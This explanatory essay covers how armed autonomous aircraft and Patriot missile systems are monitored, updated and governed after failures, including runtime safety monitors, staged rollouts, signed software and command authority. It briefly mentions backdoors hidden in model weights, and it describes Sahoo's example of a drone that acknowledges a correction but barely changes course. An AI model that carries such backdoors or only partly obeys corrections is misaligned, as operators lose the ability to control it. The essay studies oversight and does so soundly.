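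A monitor can enforce only limits that it can calculate from its measurements. A minimum altitude is easy to enforce because the margin is the current altitude minus the limit. Whether a target is lawful may depend on who is inside a truck, whether they have surrendered and how much harm an attack would do to bystanders. No simple formula covers these facts, and a monitor that relied on the fleet's own perception model would repeat that model's mistakes. The monitor could still block weapon use outside a permitted area, after a time limit or without a new target selection by the operator, and the last of these rules would prevent the attack on the way home.

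A monitor can also share a fault with the software it watches. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the error that destroyed a YFQ-42A in April 2026 was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. A monitor that used the same wrong weight and balance figures as the autopilot could have made the same error in its predictions. *GURU* (2026) notes that the nuclear industry's established defence against faults shared by identical copies is to use systems of different designs. The fleet's backup could be an older autopilot with its own source of weight data.

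Aircraft that are each safe alone can still be unsafe when they fly together. For example, two aircraft side by side near a boundary might both turn away from it and collide. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) calls this a substantially harder problem. Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance with nearby aircraft to future work.

### From the X-62A to aircraft without a pilot

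Trained AI agents flew the X-62A before Guardrails did, piloting it on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Some of the agents came from the Air Force Research Laboratory and others from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers could switch between the two groups' software in minutes. The laboratory's team could update an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours, which an official attributed largely to the aircraft's safety trip system. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

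Flights continued until September 2023. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The tests started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. In the most demanding runs, the aircraft flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

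These flights are good evidence that a team can test changed policies quickly with a pilot on board and an independent safety system, but they provide less evidence about combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors and did not face contested environments or uncooperative enemies. Officials also declined to say how often the AI won, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

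Later programmes have moved to uncrewed aircraft. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reports that a government standard let the Air Force integrate mission software from Collins Aerospace with its prototype drones, and let a YFQ-44A switch between two companies' software in flight. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that the YFQ-44A has also fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target, with human oversight of the release. This test shows that the aircraft can launch a missile, but it is weak evidence of how its software would handle a real enemy trying to deceive it.

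The newer programmes have shown that the software can move between aircraft and that the drones can carry out real tasks. The Air Force's announcements omit the figures that matter most here, such as how often an update broke a function that had worked before. The YFQ-42A's crash is the clearest public example of a serious software fault followed by a fix and a return to flight. Flight tests of that model stopped for about six weeks. The X-62A team needed only hours between some versions, but it was not recovering from a crash.

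Testers can take more risks with an aircraft that has no pilot aboard. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends adapting test safety rules to autonomous systems, partly because their failures pose a different risk to human life. Testers could then try a new policy in difficult conditions earlier, as long as people on the ground and in other aircraft stayed safe.

### Returning a few aircraft at a time

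The fleet's engineers can first run the new version in the background, where it receives the aircraft's observations and records what it would do while the old version flies. This is a safe way to find differences between the two versions, but it doesn't show what would happen after the new version first chose differently. If the new version would have turned left but the old version flew straight, the rest of the flight shows only what happened after flying straight.

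The commander can then put the new version on a few aircraft and add more if nothing goes wrong. The table shows the chance of seeing a fault at least once by the end of each stage, assuming the fault is equally likely to appear on every sortie.

| Stage | Total sorties so far | Fault appears on 1 sortie in 5 | Fault appears on 1 sortie in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unarmed aircraft over friendly territory | 10 | 89% | 18% |
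| The same two on reconnaissance missions | 30 | 99.9% | 45% |
| Six aircraft on normal missions | 90 | Over 99.9% | 84% |

Staging protects well against frequent faults and limits how many aircraft a rare fault can destroy at first. But a fault that appears only near an enemy radar will not show up over friendly territory, however many sorties the aircraft fly there.

Proving that the new version reduces losses is much harder. To tell a 5% loss rate from 15%, the fleet would need about 140 sorties with each version. This assumes a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The earlier sequential test needed only about 40 sorties on average because it compared one version with fixed loss rates, whereas here both rates are unknown.

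At 12 sorties a week, 280 sorties would take more than 23 weeks. On average, the fleet would lose 21 aircraft with the worse version and seven with the better one. No commander with 12 aircraft would accept losing 28 to compare the two versions, and the enemy might change its methods before the comparison ended.

Planners can shorten the comparison by counting only flights in which the new radar tracks the aircraft. If the old version loses 40% of these aircraft and the new version loses 5%, about 22 such flights with each version are enough, though about ten aircraft would still be lost. Planners could get an answer sooner by measuring something that happens on every flight, such as how long the radar tracks the aircraft, but the new version might reduce tracking time without reducing losses. CNAS similarly notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

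Planners should choose at random which version flies each comparable sortie, whatever they measure. Otherwise, a cautious commander would naturally send the new version on the easier missions, which would make it look better than it is.

### Improvement without a fix

Comparing a fleet's losses before and after an update can be misleading, because fleets usually attract attention after an unusually bad period. Suppose 20 fleets each fly 48 sorties a month, and each sortie has a 5% chance of losing the aircraft. The fleets will lose an average of 2.4 aircraft each that month, but the unluckiest will typically lose five or six.

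If a general orders new software for a fleet that has just lost five systems in a month, the fleet has a 91% chance of losing fewer the next month even if the new software behaves exactly like the old one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because extreme results often depend heavily on luck, which usually doesn't repeat.

When fleets really do differ, only part of the improvement comes from luck. A simple estimate is

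expected losses next month = average + *r* × (this month's losses − average)

where *r* is the share of the variation between fleets that comes from lasting differences, such as worse software or a more dangerous area. If *r* is one-third, a fleet that lost six aircraft in a month can expect to lose 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6 in the next without any fix. A report that losses had fallen by 40% after the update would then be describing what would have happened anyway.

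The best safeguard is a comparison group. Planners could leave the software unchanged on some aircraft, or on another fleet with equally bad losses, and see whether the updated aircraft improve more. If leaving the software unchanged is too dangerous, they should at least compare the updated aircraft's results with a longer record that excludes the bad month.

Luck is also a less likely explanation when the losses have a known cause. Almost all of the aircraft lost from the invented fleet had been tracked by the new radar, which is much stronger evidence of a real problem than a bad month alone. But total losses could fall after an update because the enemy had moved the radar or because the aircraft had flown near it less often. Planners should therefore compare the share of radar-tracked flights that were lost before and after the update.

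### Delivering the update

Each aircraft has to fly with the same software version that passed the tests. To ensure this, developers can sign the finished software's digital fingerprint with a secret key. Each aircraft then computes the fingerprint again, checks the digital signature with the matching public key, and refuses to install the software if anything has changed.

A signature proves where software came from, but signed software can still be unsafe. An enemy may have tampered with the training data, or with a ready-made model that the developers built on, before the software was signed. Lugo and Davis warn that model weights can carry hidden backdoors, and call for an "AI Bill of Materials" that records which data and training settings produced a model. They found that the Pentagon's software-buying rules give weak or no direction on tracing models this way.

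An enemy with a copy of an earlier software version could try to reinstall it to bring back a known weakness, and the aircraft would accept it because its signature is still valid. Designers can prevent this by having the aircraft reject version numbers lower than the current one, but that would also stop a commander from going back to an earlier version. One solution is to reissue the old software with a higher version number and a new signature.

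Updates can also leave a formation with different versions of the control policy. Suppose the old version avoids a collision by turning right and the new one by turning left. Two aircraft that meet head-on will pass safely if they have the same version, but may turn into each other's path if they have different ones. Testing each version separately would not reveal this. With three versions in service, testers have to check three mixed pairs as well as the three matching pairs.

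The F-35 programme shows how long mixed versions can last. It has two lines of software for two generations of onboard computers. By September 2025, 158 of the 812 aircraft delivered to the US services had the newer computers. To stabilise the newer aircraft, developers disabled some combat functions that already worked on the older ones. DOT&E says managing the different configurations makes testing harder, partly because there are too few suitable test aircraft.

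One advantage of mixed versions is that a single bad update cannot disable the whole fleet at once. The invented fleet can keep much of this benefit by flying one version within each formation but different versions across formations until the staged return is complete.

Before take-off, each aircraft should report the fingerprint of the software it is running. The installation may have failed, or the aircraft may have restarted with the old version, so a record that the update was sent is not enough. An aircraft that has been tampered with could also send a false report, so a separate, protected chip should compute the fingerprint and sign it. If one aircraft in a formation of four reports a different version, the planning software can hold it back or move it to another formation. The planning software should also store the version number with each flight's records, because without it no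 one can tell later which policy controlled a lost aircraft.

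## Who commands the change, and whether operators still understand the system

An armed force can test an update and install it correctly without the commander agreeing to it or the crew knowing about it. Both problems depend on how the force divides authority over its software.

### Three powers and four candidates

Changing a system after losses takes three powers: ordering a temporary measure such as a pause, altering the software, and returning the changed system to use. Each requires different knowledge. Whoever orders a pause needs to know what is happening in the field, while altering the software takes engineers with access to the code. Returning the system to use requires test results and a judgement about how much risk the mission is worth.

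The table gives the best case for and against each of four candidates. The programme office is the military staff that buys a system and manages its contract.

| | Order a holding measure | Alter the software | Return the system to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field commander | For: sees the danger first and knows what a pause would cost. Against: may fly on because the mission is urgent | For: knows what the enemy is doing now. Against: one unit's fix may break something other units need | For: answers for the harm from both delay and failure. Against: can seldom judge test results |
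| Programme office | For: receives reports from every unit. Against: a pause hurts its own schedule | For: can weigh all users' needs. Against: usually depends on the vendor's engineers | For: knows what changed and why. Against: judges its own work |
| Test authority | For: has no schedule to protect. Against: often hears of failures late | For: knows the faults in detail. Against: would then test its own work | For: is independent. Against: does not answer for soldiers harmed by delay |
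| Vendor | For: may find a fault before any user does. Against: a company could halt a military operation | For: has the code, the training data and the engineers. Against: may put commercial interests first | For: is fastest and knows the code best. Against: profits from a favourable verdict |

The power to pause should be the most widely shared, because whoever spots a fault is often not in charge of the system. Before the Patriot failure at Dhahran, the project office in Alabama knew about the clock error, but only the commanders in Saudi Arabia could restart their batteries. One workable rule would let the programme office or the test authority impose a holding measure, which would apply unless the field commander overruled it and recorded the reason. A vendor could only request a pause.

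The work of changing the software is harder to share. The vendor's engineers will usually write the code, so the programme office's real power is to decide what they work on and whether to accept the result.

Returning a system to use involves two separate judgements, which is a good reason to require two signatures. The test authority would confirm that the evidence covers the new version, and the commander would decide whether the mission justifies the remaining risk. This would delay the system's return whenever either signatory is slow. In an emergency, the commander could fly the new version unarmed while testing continues.

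After the YFQ-42A crash, General Atomics paused its own flights. That was appropriate for a prototype in testing, but few governments would want a company to have the power to stop flights during a war.

### What a vendor may change without asking

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 addresses that worry. In it, the White House orders agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Nor may any of them be able to "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" such a system. Nguyen describes this as a ban on "kill switches", backed by the threat of losing the contract.

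The memorandum does not define "materially", so the word's scope is uncertain, like that of "substantially differ" in the rule on senior review. Correcting a spelling on the operator's screen is surely immaterial and retraining a perception model is surely material, but a vendor could argue about most changes in between. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), omits the word and describes a ban on any modification without prior approval.

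"Capability" is the more demanding word, because a vendor that promises to ask first but can still send new software to the aircraft by itself has the capability that the memorandum forbids. Digital signatures can remove that capability if each aircraft in the invented fleet accepts an update only when both the vendor and the government have signed it. This would not work for an AI model that runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor could change the model without installing anything on the aircraft.

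Agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. One unapproved update would probably not count as a pattern. Termination is also a weak threat if only the vendor can maintain the software. A standard that lets the military replace one company's mission software with another's strengthens that threat.

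The clause could also slow a safety measure. Suppose the vendor discovers at two in the morning that the fleet's latest version can release a weapon after the operator has cancelled an attack. Because the clause bars the vendor from being able to switch off weapon release remotely, the vendor has to find an official who can. The government therefore needs someone with the authority to act on duty at all hours.

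Government approval also does not guarantee that operators know about a change. An official in the programme office could approve an update that the squadron only learns about during a flight.

### The new offices of 2026

On 29 June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put most American drone programmes under a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the Deputy Secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the manager a role in all three powers. The manager directs the programmes that develop the software, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational testing, and decides when systems are ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

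The manager can direct staff across the department, but this authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces", so commanders still decide whether to fly. It is unclear whether halting "fielding" includes recalling a weapon that units already have.

The largest programmes also stay outside the new office. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) lists the collaborative combat aircraft among those that remain with the services. Yet the manager's portfolio includes autonomy and swarming software. Hivemind is meant for both collaborative combat aircraft and LUCAS drones, so if engineers found a fault in it, two authorities might have to decide what to do, and one could ground its aircraft while the other kept flying.

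The case for the new office is that when authority is divided, some problems become no organisation's responsibility. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026), which announced a parallel office in August, blamed years of fragmented practices that had "dispersed accountability". The drone boat accidents off California fit that complaint, because the boats and their autonomy software came from different companies.

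The objection to this arrangement is that the manager responsible for delivering drones quickly also oversees their tests. The Deputy Secretary chairs the board that guides the manager and can also waive senior review. Independent testers could provide a check, but Scanlon reports that Hegseth cut their office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025. According to the congressional audit office, the testers now monitor only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track buying route.

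Three months later Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is meant to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. Soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs would work together in fast cycles of adaptation. The Senate had already proposed a robotics combatant command three weeks before the June order, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*.

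The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, led by Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Its memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) notes that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does not act, the memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate existing authorities.

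Such a command could put the people who see an aircraft lost and the people who can change its software under one general. A single commander might have got the corrected Patriot software to Dhahran sooner. But the commander judging whether an update is ready would also be the one who urgently needs the aircraft. The public plans do not specify who would approve a changed system's return to use, or how the command would share authority with the portfolio manager.

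### How a better update can make a team worse

Operators learn which situations cause a system to make mistakes and watch for those situations. An update can change which situations cause mistakes, and operators who do not know this will keep watching for the old ones.

Suppose the invented fleet's perception model labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 40 wrong, all of them buses labeled as trucks after dusk. The operators know this weakness, so they check every label after dusk and catch 36 of the errors. A retrained model makes only 25 errors, but they are all in daylight, on farm vehicles under trees. The operators trust daylight labels and catch only five.

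| Version | Model's errors | Caught by operators | Missed by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| New, with errors in new places | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| New, with fewer of the old errors | 30 | 27 | 3 |

The most accurate model produces the worst team. The third version is less accurate than the second but leaves the operators' habits useful.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects from a factory line were defective. An AI system recommended answers, and the players learned from experience which kinds of object it got wrong. Partway through, the researchers replaced it with a more accurate version. Teams did better when the new version kept the old pattern of errors and worse when it erred on objects players had learned to trust it with.

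Bansal and colleagues measured the compatibility of an update as

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

They also trained models on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining with more data improved accuracy but introduced many new errors. To address this, they added a penalty during training for each case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A heavier penalty makes updates more compatible but can reduce accuracy somewhat.

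Those were simple models from 2019, and a short game is only a rough guide to how trained crews behave. Soldiers may adapt faster because someone briefs them, or more slowly because they have years of habit. But the effect comes from people's expectations, so newer models do not remove it.

A single compatibility figure can be falsely reassuring. In the fleet's example, the second version gets right 935 of the 960 labels that the old version got right, a compatibility of 97.4%, yet the team misses five times as many errors. Operators need to know where the new errors are. The fleet's trainers could show them the 25 mislabelled farm vehicles and include similar errors in practice flights until the operators catch most of them. If there is no time for that, operators could check every label for the first few days, though this would slow their work.

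The same mismatch can arise without any update. In *The Controllability Trap*, a proposed framework for governing military AI agents, Sahoo (2026) warns that during long missions an agent's state drifts away from the operator's picture of it, so the agent can no longer interpret corrections properly. Sahoo proposes that agents send short summaries at set intervals and take only reversible actions whenever an operator fails to confirm a summary. For the fleet, the first summary after take-off could include what the new version does differently.

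### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Twelve years after Dhahran, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and a friendly aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. The second shootdown happened after commanders had introduced a temporary measure to prevent another.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

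Two days later, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it (FlightGlobal, 2004). The pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Nathan White. By then, units had put their launchers on standby. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted another check before each shot. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of how its crews had lost vigilance.

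Interference between radars then created a false track of a ballistic missile. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18.

The standby rule had changed the meaning of a familiar order. "Ready" had been the launchers' normal state, but under the rule, going to "ready" in automatic mode amounted to permission to fire. Hawley concludes that the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A temporary measure can therefore cause the same problem as a software update, and crews need practice with it too.

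Investigators of the Tornado's loss emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's transponder, which answers radio challenges to show that an aircraft is friendly. Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. A minister told the UK Parliament (2004) that the British inquiry also listed the transponder, but added the battery's wide criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile. FlightGlobal (2004) adds the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The transponder had probably lost power, though it appeared to the aircrew to be working.

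The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, looked for causes common to all three incidents and found three main weaknesses:

- The identification system, Mode IV, "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this many times, and the board was puzzled that no one had fixed it.
- Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.
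- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

Automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong shot at each would produce two shootdowns on average.

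The system did well against the missiles. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The failures came from using a mode built for one kind of war in a different kind of war. Hawley traces the mode's logic to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit.

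Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Army came out of the first Gulf War overconfident in the automatic mode, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley considers "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" to be in effect fully automated.

After the third incident, commanders quickly barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted identification signal, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Air Force also barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the fight. By luck, Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriots needed to stop.

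Changes to the software are less well documented. The Defense Science Board called for new software, displays and training to give operators more control, and expected the Army to gradually add components from a newer air defence system until about 2015. Hawley reports that the Army added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen training much. In tests of later software upgrades, operators still had similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script.

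An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In 2007, White's widow sued Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database.

### Did the correction change what the system does?

The Patriot order to go to "ready" changed far more than the tactical director intended. A correction can also change too little. Sahoo proposes a measure for this, the correction impact ratio:

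CIR = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour

A ratio of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a ratio near 0 means the system accepted it but carried on much as before. Sahoo would certify a system only if it scores at least 0.9 on large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 on moderate ones.

In Sahoo's invented example, eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and the commander tells them to ignore it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, which gives it a ratio of 0.4, below the threshold of 0.6. The commander then resets the beliefs the drone formed from the false data, and the drone scores 0.88 on a later test.

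Sahoo acknowledges that the measures in this proposal still need calibrating. The proposal is meant for language-model agents that interpret orders and revise their own plans, but the same ratio could be applied to a software update. The denominator is difficult to calculate because an instruction such as "fly more carefully near radars" doesn't specify a numerical change.

The fleet's planners could turn it into one with recorded flights. Suppose they have 200 recordings of encounters with radars, and the commander marks 50 in which the aircraft should have turned away. The old policy turned away in ten of these, so the intended change is 40 more turns. In the simulator, the new policy turns away in 34 of the 50:

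CIR = (34 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) = 0.6

The update narrowly passes if it is classed as a moderate correction but fails if classed as a large one. Someone has to choose the category in advance, or the developers will be tempted to class every disappointing update as moderate.

The commander should also mark the recordings before the developers begin retraining. Otherwise the developers could define the intended change as whatever the new policy does. The 150 unmarked recordings matter as much as the 50 marked ones. If the new policy also turns away in 60 of the unmarked recordings, it has corrected the old fault by abandoning missions, which the ratio does not show.

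Another weakness is that Sahoo measures the actual change as a distance, which ignores direction. If planners want routes 25 km from a radar instead of 15 km and the new policy flies at 5 km, it scores 1 because it has moved 10 km, even though it moved towards the radar. A policy that flies at 40 km scores 2.5, although it may be too far away to photograph anything. A usable version would count movement in the wrong direction as negative and set an upper limit as well as a lower one.

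### An overnight update and a strike on the wrong vehicle

Suppose the fleet's commander authorises an armed mission on Monday evening, and the programme office installs an approved update overnight. Under the old version, an aircraft that lost sight of its target for two seconds stopped tracking it and prompted the operator to select a target again. The new version searches for ten seconds before prompting the operator, because targets had been escaping behind buildings. On Tuesday the operator selects a military truck, which passes behind a warehouse. A bus comes out on the other side, and the aircraft mistakes it for the truck. The operator sees no prompt and assumes that nothing has changed, and the weapon hits the bus.

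Everyone involved could claim to have done their job properly. The operator chose a lawful target, and the commander authorised a system with a good record. The programme office released an approved update, and the vendor delivered what the office had ordered. The state remains responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, but that does not settle who within them should answer for the mistake.

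A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask what each person knew, what they had the authority to stop, and whether they had time to stop it. The operator had a few seconds to act and, through no fault of their own, an outdated understanding of the system. Punishing the operator would repeat what Hawley saw as the error in the Patriot case.

A commander's responsibility depends on whether they were warned of the change. Commanders are responsible for the decision to fly if they had received a clear description of the longer search, or if they ignored a pre-flight report that the aircraft were running an unfamiliar version. A commander who had no warning authorised a different system from the one that flew.

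Most of the responsibility then falls on the official who released the update without telling the squadron, since that person knew about the change and had the authority and a whole night to tell them. The testers also share responsibility if they never tried the new version with a target that disappears among similar vehicles, as does the vendor if it concealed the longer search or changed the software without approval.

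The White House's June memorandum does not resolve the case. Its statement that commanders are accountable "at every level of command" covers obligations on free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not wrong strikes in general.

A mission order should name the software version and lapse if that version changes, which would prevent much of the confusion. The commander could then renew the order after reading a short notice of what the new version does differently, or fly with the old version if it is still safe. This rule could delay an urgent mission by minutes, or longer if the commander is asleep.

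Commanders may be unable to judge a retrained network and may sign anything, so their signature should make them responsible only for the decision to fly on the information in the notice. The notice's author would be responsible for its accuracy and completeness. For Tuesday's mission, the notice needed only one line: after losing sight of a target, the aircraft now searches for ten seconds before asking.
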